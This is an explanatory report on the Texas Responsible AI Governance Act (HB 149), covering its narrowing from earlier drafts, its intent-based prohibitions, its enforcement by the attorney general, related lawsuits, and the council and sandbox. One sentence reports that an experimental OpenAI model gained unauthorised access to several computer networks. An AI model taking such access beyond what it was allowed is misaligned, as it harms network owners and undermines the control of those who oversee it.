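# The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149) and its first year in force

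## What does the Act forbid, and what was removed before it passed?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149) governs how people and public bodies may build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of uses, in most cases only when someone intended the harm, and requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people about certain uses of AI. The state attorney general enforces it. The Act also creates an advisory council and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products while the state waives some of its rules.

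The Act's author, the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione, had first proposed a much bigger bill. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) traces the project to meetings that he and Senator Tan Parker held with specialists in AI, technology and consumer advocacy. Another Republican senator, Charles Schwertner, sponsored HB 149 in the Senate.

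### Whom the Act covers

The final text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. It has no size threshold. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, that can influence the physical or virtual world. This definition covers spam filters as well as chatbots. A developer makes an AI system that someone provides in Texas, free or for money, and a deployer puts one to use there. A governmental entity is any state or local body that exercises governmental functions, except hospital districts and public universities.

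The Act's wide coverage raises the question of whether Texas can enforce it against companies based elsewhere. Sherri Greenberg, who works on AI policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the attorney general could enforce the law wherever the system is based. But the Texas Civil Justice League, a tort-reform group, warned in its summary of the House committee's version, *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, that Texas courts may lack jurisdiction over companies with too few contacts in the state, which could leave the bill "largely unenforceable". That doubt is stronger for a company whose model reaches Texans only inside somebody else's product than for one that sells to them directly.

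### From the 2024 draft to the signed Act

Capriglione drafted the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* in 2024, before he filed any bill. The draft focused on high-risk systems, meaning AI that contributes to important decisions about a person, such as hiring, lending, housing or parole. Developers, distributors and deployers of these systems would have owed consumers reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful impact on a protected group as well as unlawful treatment. Deployers would have needed trained people to oversee the decisions. Consumers could have sued over a banned use for a court order and legal fees, but not for damages.

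HB 1709, which Capriglione filed on 23 December 2024 as the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, dropped the draft's right to sue, human-oversight duty and ban on emotion recognition. It also removed the word "impact" from the definition of algorithmic discrimination. A less visible change narrowed the category of high-risk systems from AI that was a contributing factor in a decision to AI that weighed more heavily than any other factor. If a lender gave an AI score 30% of the weight in a loan decision and the applicant's income 40%, the draft would have covered that system, but HB 1709 would not.

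Capriglione's HB 1709 still contained a full compliance regime. A developer would have had to give each deployer a written report on a high-risk system's limits, performance and training data. The deployer would have had to assess the system every year and again within 90 days of a substantial change, follow a written risk policy, and notify regulators and affected consumers if it found that the system had discriminated. Consumers would have learned that they were dealing with AI, what it was for and which factors it would use. They could also have appealed a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights and demanded an explanation.

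HB 1709 never reached a House committee. On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed HB 149, again titled the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which dropped nearly all of those duties and the category of high-risk systems. The new bill confined the disclosure duty, the ban on social scoring and the limits on biometric identification to government. For private companies it introduced the intent standard, under which a use is unlawful only if the developer or deployer intended the forbidden result. The March text still defined "sensitive personal attribute", although it no longer included the HB 1709 rule that had used the term, a ban on inferring people's race, religion or politics from biometric data.

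HB 149 imposes fewer duties than HB 1709 would have, but it drops the exemption for small businesses, so its rules apply to firms that HB 1709 would have exempted. It also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI, while HB 1709 would have overridden only local rules on high-risk systems, so Texas cities cannot restore the protections that the legislature removed.

The March text also added a ban on AI systems that intentionally discriminate by political viewpoint, and it barred online services from using AI to block or demote users for political speech. A separate clause prohibited AI from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. TCJL's summary shows that the political-viewpoint ban and the trade-practices clause were still in the bill after the House committee rewrote it on 2 April, along with a new bar on private lawsuits. Three weeks later, both provisions were gone from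 the text that the full House passed, under the names of Capriglione, Button and colleagues. A clause on constitutional rights had replaced the political-viewpoint ban. The rights to appeal and to an explanation were also gone, and insurers had gained an exception.

The Senate committee's rewrite of Capriglione's bill (2025) introduced the current definition of an AI system, a banking exception, a stricter disclosure duty for health care and broader exemptions from the biometric privacy law. It also dropped a requirement for companies to tell the consumer who complained when they correct a violation. A Senate floor amendment added the definition of governmental entity, which excludes universities and hospital districts.

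| Provision | 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments by deployers | Twice a year | Yearly | No | No |
| Disclosure by private businesses | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | No | Health care providers only |
| Right to appeal and to an explanation | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | Any AI system | No |
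| Consumer's right to sue | For banned uses | No | No | Expressly barred |
| Ban on emotion recognition without consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on social scoring | Everyone | Everyone | Government only | Government only |
| Ban on political-viewpoint discrimination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Exemption for small businesses | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Both chambers backed the bill by wide margins. According to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), the House gave it preliminary approval by 137 to 10 on 22 April and passed it by 146 to 3 the next day. The Senate unanimously approved an amended version on 23 May, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17 on 30 May.

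The bill narrowed sharply between December and March, and two accounts offer different reasons. The law firm Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) points to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which called for removing burdens on AI companies, and places the cuts after it. The Texas Tribune points to resistance from the technology industry. The two explanations are compatible, but neither account quotes Capriglione on his reasons, so we can only guess how much each factor mattered.

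### The prohibitions that remain

Four rules bind private companies and individuals. The first bars them from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage a person to self-harm, harm someone else or commit a crime. The other three concern discrimination, constitutional rights and sexual content, and they do not all require the same state of mind.

The Act bars developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", where the discrimination violates state or federal law. Protected classes include race, sex, age, religion and disability. Because such discrimination was already illegal, the rule adds a new enforcer and new penalties to existing law. Under the Act, disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. If an employer's screening tool rejects older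 applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, the attorney general can use those figures but also needs other evidence of intent, such as a message showing that the employer wanted fewer older staff. Other civil rights laws still apply to that employer.

The discrimination rule has exceptions for insurers and banks. It does not apply to an insurer providing insurance services if the insurance statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices already cover that insurer, whether or not it obeys them. This exception extends to the developer of an AI system that the insurer uses. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the rule if it obeys all state and federal banking laws. Both exceptions are limited to discrimination, so insurers and banks remain subject to the Act's other prohibitions.

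A violation of the constitutional-rights rule is harder to prove, because the rule applies only when someone develops or deploys a system with the "sole intent" of infringing or impairing rights under the United States Constitution. Suppose a contractor builds a system for a city that tracks the mayor's critics and also detects vandalism. If a court reads "sole" literally, the second purpose would defeat the case, even if the contractor deliberately built the system to infringe the critics' rights. The rule is also limited because most constitutional rights restrain governments, not private companies, and the Act says the section creates no new rights.

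The Act's rules on sexual content use both the sole-intent and ordinary-intent standards. The Act forbids developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. HB 1709 would have banned any system "capable of producing" such images, which could have covered most general-purpose image generators, but the Act's wording excludes them. Capriglione's March text instructed courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when judging a system's purpose, but the final text omits that guidance. The Act also forbids intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct in text while imitating a child, without requiring sole intent. The House version covered chatbots "capable of" such conversations, and the Senate committee limited the rule to chatbots that engage in them.

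Two more prohibitions apply only to government. A governmental entity may not use AI to rate people on their behaviour or personal characteristics, known as social scoring, if the score may lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or a violation of legal rights. It also may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without that person's consent. This ban applies only if gathering the data would infringe a right the person already has under state or federal law, so it forbids little that was lawful before.

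### Who must disclose the use of AI

Violating the disclosure duties does not require proof of intent. A government agency that offers an AI system meant to interact with consumers must tell them, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with AI. The notice must be in plain language, and it is required even if the fact would be obvious to a reasonable person. The agency may provide it through a link to another web page. The legislature wrote "governmental agency" in this section instead of the defined term "governmental entity", so it is unclear whether a public university must make this disclosure for its chatbot. A state agency also need not carry out a mandatory duty under the Act in any year for which the legislature has not specifically funded that duty.

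A separate health care provision requires providers to tell patients, or their representatives, when AI is used in a service or treatment. They must do so by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Nothing in the provision limits it to public hospitals, so private clinics appear to be covered. But the required notice was written for government chatbots and says that the consumer "is interacting with" AI. That wording fits a symptom-checking chatbot well enough, but it fits poorly when a radiologist uses software to read a scan, because the patient never uses the software.

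Outside health care, the Act leaves a private business free to put an AI agent on its customer service line without telling anyone.

### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company's general-purpose chatbot encourages a depressed user, over several weeks, to hurt himself. The company never wanted this, and its policies forbid such replies, but its safeguards failed.

The attorney general could easily show that the company deployed the chatbot and that its replies encouraged self-harm. The phrase "intentionally aims", which the Act does not define, would be harder to satisfy. On a strict reading, the state must prove that encouraging self-harm was the company's purpose, and on these facts it would lose. On a looser reading, the state would only need to prove knowledge, which it could do by showing that managers saw the transcripts, understood that more conversations like them would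 follow, and changed nothing. The strict reading looks stronger because "aims" already implies a purpose, and the March text had barred systems "intentionally developed or deployed to incite" these harms, which refers to the intention of the people who build and release the system. Lawyers for the state might argue that the chatbot's own apparent goal counts, but that seems unlikely to work because the prohibition begins with "a person may not".

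Evidence of purpose would have to come from the system's instructions, the choice of training material, the marketing or the company's internal messages. Someone who trained a chatbot on posts urging suicide and released it into a support forum to push people towards suicide would plainly break the rule. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous replies because it was tuned to keep users talking probably would not, even if the company had been careless.

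Two other provisions favour the company. Courts must presume, until the state proves otherwise, that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but no rule in the chapter requires reasonable care. HB 1709 attached a similar presumption to duties that the final Act left out, and it is hard to say what the surviving version does. The Act also shields a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback or its own testing. Capriglione's March text gave this defence to a company that "discovers and cures" the problem, but the final text mentions only discovery.

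HB 1709 would not necessarily have settled the case. Its manipulation ban covered systems with a harmful "effect" as well as those with a harmful objective, but only if they used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Its duty of reasonable care concerned discrimination, not self-harm. The bill also kept many ordinary chatbots out of the high-risk category, provided they only answered questions or gave customer service recommendations and were subject to a policy against harmful content. Narrowing the bill therefore removed much more protection against biased decisions than against dangerous conversations.

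### The change to the biometric privacy law

Texas already had a law against capturing a person's biometric identifiers, such as a fingerprint, voiceprint or record of face geometry, for a commercial purpose without notice and consent. The Act loosens that law in some ways and tightens it in others.

The Act tightens the meaning of consent. A photograph of someone on the internet, such as one posted by a friend, does not show that she agreed to a company capturing her face geometry. It might if she made the photograph public herself, an exception the Senate committee added to the House version.

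The Act then exempts most AI development from the biometric law. A company may train, process and store biometric identifiers to develop or offer AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual. AI built for security, fraud prevention or the investigation of illegal activity is also exempt. If a company collects faces for training and later uses them for a commercial purpose that isn't exempt, the old law's penalties and its rules on possession and destruction apply. The amendment looks like a gain for developers, because the stricter consent rule doesn't protect people whose faces go into an exempt training set. A breach of the biometric law now also counts as a breach of the Act, so a private company can violate the Act this way without any of the intentions described above.

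### The case against the bill, from both sides

Business groups objected mainly to HB 1709. The industry called it too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune, and TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) describes "aggressive pushback" from technology companies and free-market groups. HB 1709 would have required a large lender with a single AI credit model to get a report from its supplier, complete a yearly assessment, adopt a risk policy, notify customers and provide a way to handle appeals.

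Some free-market critics opposed the shorter bill too. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* says the group advised voting no unless the bill was substantially amended, arguing that it could expand the regulatory state and cost taxpayers heavily. The Tribune's figures were $25 million and 20 new staff. NY1 (2025) reported a worry that the rules would hold Texas back in competition with China. But opposition had shrunk, and the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the House hearing on 26 March shows only one witness testifying against HB 149, from Americans for Prosperity. The Texas Association of Business and the technology trade group TechNet testified without taking a side.

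Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on "real harms" but told The Texas Tribune that it lacked strong enforcement because citizens could not sue. He said such laws often end up as "a lot of nice words and sentiments". David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, who testified for the bill, saw the lack of private lawsuits as a strength because companies would get clear rules and protection from a "litigious hellscape".

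Another argument that the law is too weak draws on the legislature's own papers. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". An intent standard does not cover accidental harm, which HB 1709's assessments and duty of care were meant to address, at least where bias was concerned.

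Capriglione defended the bill as a compromise, telling NY1 that it had been "a delicate balancing act" between continued innovation and significant potential risks. His defense addresses the charge of overregulation better than it addresses Welch's objection, because it does not explain why the prohibitions should depend on intent.

One of the deleted duties may return. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* reported on 4 December 2026 that Representative Suleman Lalani had filed House Bill 914 for the 2027 session. From 1 September 2027, it would extend the government's disclosure duty to businesses and other private entities whose AI systems interact with consumers. The bill would cover nearly every such company but require it to disclose only that the customer is dealing with AI. HB 1709 would have required a much fuller notice, but only for high-risk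 systems.

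## How is the Act enforced, and has anyone been penalised?

Only the Texas attorney general can sue over a violation of the Act. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Act or use it as the basis for a private suit under "any other law". Ken Paxton, a Republican, has held the office throughout the Act's first year, and it is unclear whether he has penalised anyone under it. His prominent cases against technology companies, including an October 2026 suit against OpenAI, rest on other laws.

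### Complaints and demands for information

The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* requires the attorney general to provide an online mechanism for consumers to report violations. After receiving a complaint that way, the office may send a civil investigative demand, a legally binding request for information before any lawsuit. The office can request high-level descriptions of the AI system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance measures, known limitations and safeguards after release, and any other documents "reasonably necessary" to the investigation.

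Most of that list concerns the AI system, but most of the Act's prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a summary of a hiring tool's known limitations would rarely show that an employer wanted fewer older workers. Internal messages might, but the attorney general would have to request them under the catch-all for other documents, and the employer could dispute how many are necessary. A company can also wait until the demand arrives to write its descriptions, because the legislature dropped HB 1709's requirement to prepare such reports in advance.

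The attorney general can send the demand only to the person named in the complaint. If a patient complains about a clinic's chatbot, the attorney general can use this power to question the clinic but not the vendor that built it. Job applicants may have trouble using the complaint mechanism at all, because it is for consumers, and the Legislature defined a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one. Since the Act bans intentional discrimination in hiring, that definition leaves out some of the people most likely to have something to report.

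The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to post the complaint mechanism, and it is unclear whether the office created one specifically for the Act. In June, its complaint page was already directing complaints about AI systems to its privacy form, which also handles data breaches and misuse of personal information. That form may be enough, since the Act does not require a separate page. But the complaint page did not mention the Act, and a company that received a demand could argue that a general privacy form is not the mechanism the legislature required.

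Another Texas law, section 2054.710 of the Government Code, also requires an AI complaint page. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page*, took effect on 1 September 2025 and requires the attorney general to set up the page with the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state technology agency. Anyone may use the page to report that an AI system unlawfully harmed them or infringed their constitutional rights or livelihood. The complaint goes to DIR, and the complainant may ask DIR for an explanation. One page could serve both laws. If the attorney general runs separate pages, however, a complaint under section 2054.710 would not allow the office to issue a demand under the Act, because that requires a complaint made through the Act's own mechanism.

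The attorney general can sue without a complaint. The Act lets the office send a notice of violation whenever it determines that someone has broken the law, whatever the source of its evidence. The office could have sent a notice on 1 January 2026 and sued on 2 March.

### Notice and the 60-day cure period

Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice identifying the provisions at issue and wait until the 60th day after sending it. To prevent a suit, the recipient must correct the violation before then and state in writing that it has done so, has provided documents showing how, and has changed its policies as needed to prevent a repeat.

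The Act does not define a cure. A clinic that forgot to tell patients about its AI can start telling them, but it is hard to see how a company could cure the harm to someone who has already acted on a chatbot's encouragement to hurt himself. The penalty rules cover uncurable violations, but the 60-day wait still applies to them, and it applies to injunctions too. If someone released a chatbot in order to push people towards suicide, the attorney general would have to rely on another law to get a court order during those 60 days.

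### Lawsuits, penalties and licences

If the recipient does not cure the violation, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, an injunction and the state's legal and investigative costs. The court decides whether the violation was curable, and if it finds that it was not, the penalty is at least six times as high.

| Violation | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Curable, or breach of a written cure statement | $10,000 each | $12,000 each |
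| Uncurable | $80,000 each | $200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000 a day | $40,000 a day |

A violation that continues for 30 days therefore costs between $60,000 and $1.2 million in daily penalties. The wording seems to allow a court to add one penalty for a curable violation, which would bring the total to between $70,000 and $1,212,000. The Act does not say when the daily count starts. After 60 days, a company that ignored the notice would owe $120,000 to $2.4 million if the count starts with the notice, but no daily penalties yet if it starts when the cure period ends.

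It is also unclear how courts should count violations. Suppose a clinic failed to tell 500 patients that it used AI in their treatment. The penalty would be $10,000 to $12,000 if this counted as a single curable violation, but $5 million to $6 million if it counted as one for each patient.

The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, although the Act does not rule out an injunction. A defendant that believes in good faith it has not broken the law can ask for an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment (a court ruling on whether its conduct was lawful).

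If a state licence holder is found to have violated the Act, the agency that issued the licence may also suspend or revoke it, put the holder on probation, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. The agency can do this only if the attorney general recommends it. These sanctions are a serious threat to a doctor, but not to an AI developer that needs no Texas licence.

### The defences and the presumption of reasonable care

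A defendant is not liable if another person uses its AI system in a way the Act prohibits. If a developer sold a general-purpose image generator and a customer turned it into a service for making illegal deepfakes, the attorney general would have to pursue the customer.

The Act also protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways: through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Testing includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with a recognised risk management framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.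 Complying with a framework is not a defence by itself.

Read literally, the discovery defence is extremely broad. It does not require the company to cure the violation or to find it before the attorney general does. The feedback can come from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred", which could describe the attorney general sending a notice. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would let almost every defendant escape liability. The Act also requires courts to apply it broadly to protect people from known and foreseeable risks. But a company that found a violation in its own tests and left the system running would have a serious argument that it is not liable.

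The Act retains a presumption that the defendant used reasonable care, although it imposes no duty to do so. This presumption is a separate provision and applies whether or not the defendant follows NIST's guidance. It probably adds little in a case that requires intent, since the state must already prove something harder than carelessness. It might help with the disclosure duties, which do not require intent. A clinic whose software failed to display a notice could cite the presumption and argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the disclosure rule makes no exception for careful providers. A judge might still give a careful clinic a penalty near the bottom of the range.

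### The cases Texas has brought

In June 2026 The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton had filed at least two dozen suits against large technology companies in five years. It lists several laws he has used, including the biometric privacy law behind a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta and the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. The article describes the Act only as an additional tool, citing Joanna Forster, a lawyer who represents technology companies, and names no case that used it. Paxton may have used the Act less visibly, since it does not require the attorney general to publish demands or notices, and a company that cures a violation in time never has to appear in court.

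Texas was applying the DTPA to AI companies before the Act took effect. In September 2024, Paxton settled with Pieces Technology, a health care technology company. Law360 (2024) described this as the first attorney general settlement under a state consumer protection act to involve generative AI. In August 2025, after Governor Abbott signed the Act, Paxton announced an investigation of two chatbot developers. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the office sent them civil investigative demands over concerns that their chatbots posed as licensed mental health professionals and promised confidentiality while logging what users said.

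Paxton kept using the DTPA after the Act took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes several actions in May 2026, including DTPA suits against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp, as well as an investigation of Meta's AI-powered smart glasses.

In August 2026 Texas joined a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general (2026), who objected that an experimental model had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. The Act would have been little help in this case, because its rule on crime covers systems intended to make a person commit a crime, and here the model itself did the hacking. An experimental model might also not count as deployed, in which case Texas could not seek a penalty.

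Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County district court on 23 October 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the suit as a consumer protection case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, a 2023 state law. By that account, Texas made no claim under HB 149.

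Texas alleges that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, that the chatbot promotes self-harm, and that the company does not properly check users' ages. The state wants up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation and disgorgement, which would make the defendants give up assets. It is also asking the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and from releasing any new model to Texans until an independent evaluator approves it. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

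Klibanoff also noted that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Users had made pornographic deepfakes with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company. California had opened an investigation, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. The Act would be difficult to use against Grok because its deepfake ban has a sole-intent requirement, but that does not explain why Texas took no action under its other laws.

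### Why the DTPA may be the easier tool

The self-harm allegation against OpenAI would be much harder to prove under the Act because the Act requires proof of intent. Under the DTPA, Texas can argue that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe when it was not, using the company's public statements and records of harmful conversations as evidence.

Texas also reads the DTPA very broadly. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the state claims it can pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. On this view, an old or obscure statement can be enough for a case if the company's practices do not match it. Defendants can contest the state's interpretation in court.

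The DTPA also lets the state avoid the 60-day cure period, which covers only violations of the Act. To include a claim under the Act on 23 October, Paxton would have had to notify OpenAI by 24 August. OpenAI could then have tried to defeat that claim by changing ChatGPT before the deadline.

The Act's larger penalties are a reason to use it instead of the DTPA. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 from OpenAI for each DTPA violation, while $10,000 is the minimum penalty for a curable violation of the Act. The Act may also work better where a company has deceived nobody. If a landlord deliberately set an AI screening tool to reject applicants of one religion but made no claims about how it chose tenants, a deception case would be difficult, but the Act's ban on intentional discrimination would apply.

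### The next attorney general

Paxton lost his Senate race and leaves office in January 2027. His successor, the Dallas state senator Nathan Johnson, will be the state's first Democratic attorney general in almost 30 years. *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus as saying that the attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue". Johnson could therefore enforce the Act more actively without a change in the law.

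In an interview in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), Johnson listed consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and market competition among his most urgent priorities and said the attorney general's office has neglected them. The office has sued many technology companies under Paxton, but Johnson also objects to how Paxton chose his targets. In Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026), he accused Paxton of sparing companies affiliated with Musk and promised not to be "selective in my enforcement".

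During the campaign, Johnson promised to spend his first 30 days auditing the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws for gaps that AI has opened, and then to give the legislature specific recommendations. Fisher Phillips' *Texas AG Candidate Wants to Reshape Workplace AI Rules* (2026) describes two gaps he sees in the Act. It does not stop employers from using AI to manipulate wage negotiations, and it does not require them to disclose when AI helped decide whom to dismiss. Johnson also wants the office's Consumer Protection Division to publish a regular report on new technological risks.

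Johnson could not close those gaps or loosen the intent standard without the legislature, and Fisher Phillips expected Republicans to keep control of both chambers. He could set up a clearly labelled complaint page for the Act, issue demands and send notices on his own authority. He will also have to decide what to do with the OpenAI suit if it is still pending in January. Paxton's office has dropped nearly two dozen contentious cases since the election, but those The Gilmer Mirror named were against nonprofits and out-of-state doctors, not technology companies.

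## Do the AI council and the regulatory sandbox exist yet?

The Act established the council and the sandbox in law on 1 January 2026, but neither appears to be operating. In August, Tony Sauerhoff, the executive director of the Department of Information Resources (DIR), told its board that appointments to the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The sandbox in that headline is a separate programme that another law created for government agencies. As of early December, there was no public sign that anyone had joined the council or that a private company was testing a product in the Act's sandbox.

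### What the council would do

The council has seven seats. The governor appoints three members and picks the chair, while the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. Members serve staggered four-year terms. They must live in Texas and know about at least one of several fields, such as AI, data privacy, public policy or anticompetitive practices. The council may hire staff and set up an advisory board of outside experts.

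The Texas Legislature gave the council mainly research and advisory work. The council is supposed to publish a study of how the law currently regulates AI, identify rules that impede innovation, and advise state agencies on using AI to work more efficiently. It is also supposed to recommend changes to the Penal Code and the state's product liability law where AI threatens public safety or individual freedom. The product liability work could be the most important, because people can often win product liability claims without proving that the manufacturer intended harm. A change to that law might cover a careless chatbot company that the Act's own prohibitions would probably miss.

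The council must also evaluate whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation and whether they use AI to censor users or competitors. The legislature removed the March text's ban on using AI to suppress political speech online, so censorship is now only a subject for the council to study. The Act does not bar AI companies' employees from serving on the council, which seems risky because the council is supposed to look for regulatory capture.

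The council cannot adopt rules, issue binding guidance or override a state agency, so companies have no legal duty to follow its recommendations. It must train state agencies and local governments in using AI.

### How the sandbox would work

The sandbox would let a company test an AI system on the Texas market without the licence or registration that state law would otherwise require. To apply, the company must describe the system and its intended use, assess its benefits and its possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. It must also prove that it complies with any federal AI laws. Both DIR and any state agency that would normally regulate the company must approve the application. The test can last up to 36 months, and DIR can extend it for good cause. The Act sets no limit on the length of an extension.

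During the test, the attorney general cannot charge the company with breaking a waived law, and state agencies cannot fine it or revoke its licence for doing so. The Act's own prohibitions and disclosure duties still apply. But the Act does not list the laws that DIR can waive, and it protects no other state law from a waiver. Read literally, it might even allow DIR to waive the DTPA, the consumer protection law that Texas is using against OpenAI. That would be surprising, because the programme is designed mainly to waive licensing requirements.

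Every quarter, the company must report to DIR on the system's performance, its risks and the feedback from people using it. The council or a regulating agency can recommend removing the company from the programme if the system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare, or violates federal law or a state law that still applies. DIR appears to make the final decision. Each year DIR must tell the legislature how many participants there are, how their systems have performed and which laws it thinks should change.

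### A medical AI company in the sandbox

If a company's AI system adjusted patients' blood pressure medication without a doctor reviewing each change, Texas would probably treat this as practising medicine, which requires a licence that software cannot hold.

The company could apply to DIR, which would probably involve the Texas Medical Board. The board could block the test by refusing approval. If both approved the test, the company could treat patients for three years and would file 12 quarterly reports.

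If the system then gave a patient a dangerous dose, the Medical Board could not punish the company for practising without a licence, but it could recommend ending the test. The patient could probably still sue for negligence, because the sandbox's protection mentions only the attorney general and state agencies. Federal medical device rules would still apply, since Texas cannot waive them.

The company might not have to tell patients that it was using AI, even though DIR cannot waive the disclosure duty. The Act defines health care services as services provided by a licensed individual, so if no licensed individual took part, the company could argue that the duty never applied. That argument might fail, because the duty also covers "treatment", which the Act does not define. A clinic using the same system under a doctor's licence would clearly have to tell its patients.

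The sandbox is much less useful to a company that needs no state licence. A business testing an AI agent on its customer service line would have to file quarterly reports and would gain very little, because it can already run the same test without DIR's permission. Most applicants are therefore likely to come from licensed fields such as medicine and finance.

### The sandbox that does exist

Senate Bill 1964, another 2025 law, governs how state and local government uses AI. It created the sandbox that DIR now runs. DIR first tested the sandbox internally, and by August it had early-stage projects with six state agencies. Several other agencies had expressed interest.

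The two programmes do different things. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) on a late draft of SB 1964 describes a sandbox that helps public bodies work with vendors to test AI systems before deploying them. A private company could take part as a vendor to a public body but could not use the programme to sell an unlicensed medical service to the public. Sauerhoff told the board that DIR isolates the test environments, controls access to them, and can delete an environment and its data after a test.

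The Act's council is also easy to confuse with two other bodies. In February 2024 Governor Abbott appointed four people to an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council that studied AI in state agencies (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, 2024). In November 2025 he filled eight seats on the advisory board for SB 1964, including one with the chief information officer of the Texas Workforce Commission (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025).

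| Body or programme | Law | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | The Act | Advise the legislature and state agencies | Appointments pending in August 2026 |
| Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board | SB 1964 | Help state agencies that use AI | Eight members appointed in November 2025 |
| Private-sector sandbox | The Act | Waive licensing and other rules during tests | No known participants |
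| Public-sector sandbox | SB 1964 | Let public bodies test AI before using it | Six agencies in August 2026 |

DIR must prescribe the application form for the Act's sandbox through a formal rule, so it cannot open the sandbox without public notice. It does not appear to have proposed such a rule. The AI rules it published in the Texas Register in November 2025 concern a code of ethics for state and local government, not the sandbox, according to GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use*.

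### Did the legislature pay for any of this?

Section 9 of the Act excuses state agencies from duties that the legislature has not specifically funded, but it lets them pay for the work from other funds. An agency that skips a duty must certify this in its next budget request to the Legislative Budget Board, which prepares cost estimates for lawmakers. The agency must also estimate what the duty would cost.

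HB 149 itself appropriated no money. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) on the bill estimated that DIR would need about $4.1 million a year, before staff benefits and equipment. That included $1.1 million for eight new employees, $2 million for cloud computing, and $1 million for audits and technical support. Each AI system in the sandbox could cost $50,000 to $400,000. The attorney general's office would need more, about $15 million over two years, including $8 million for expert consultants and witnesses.

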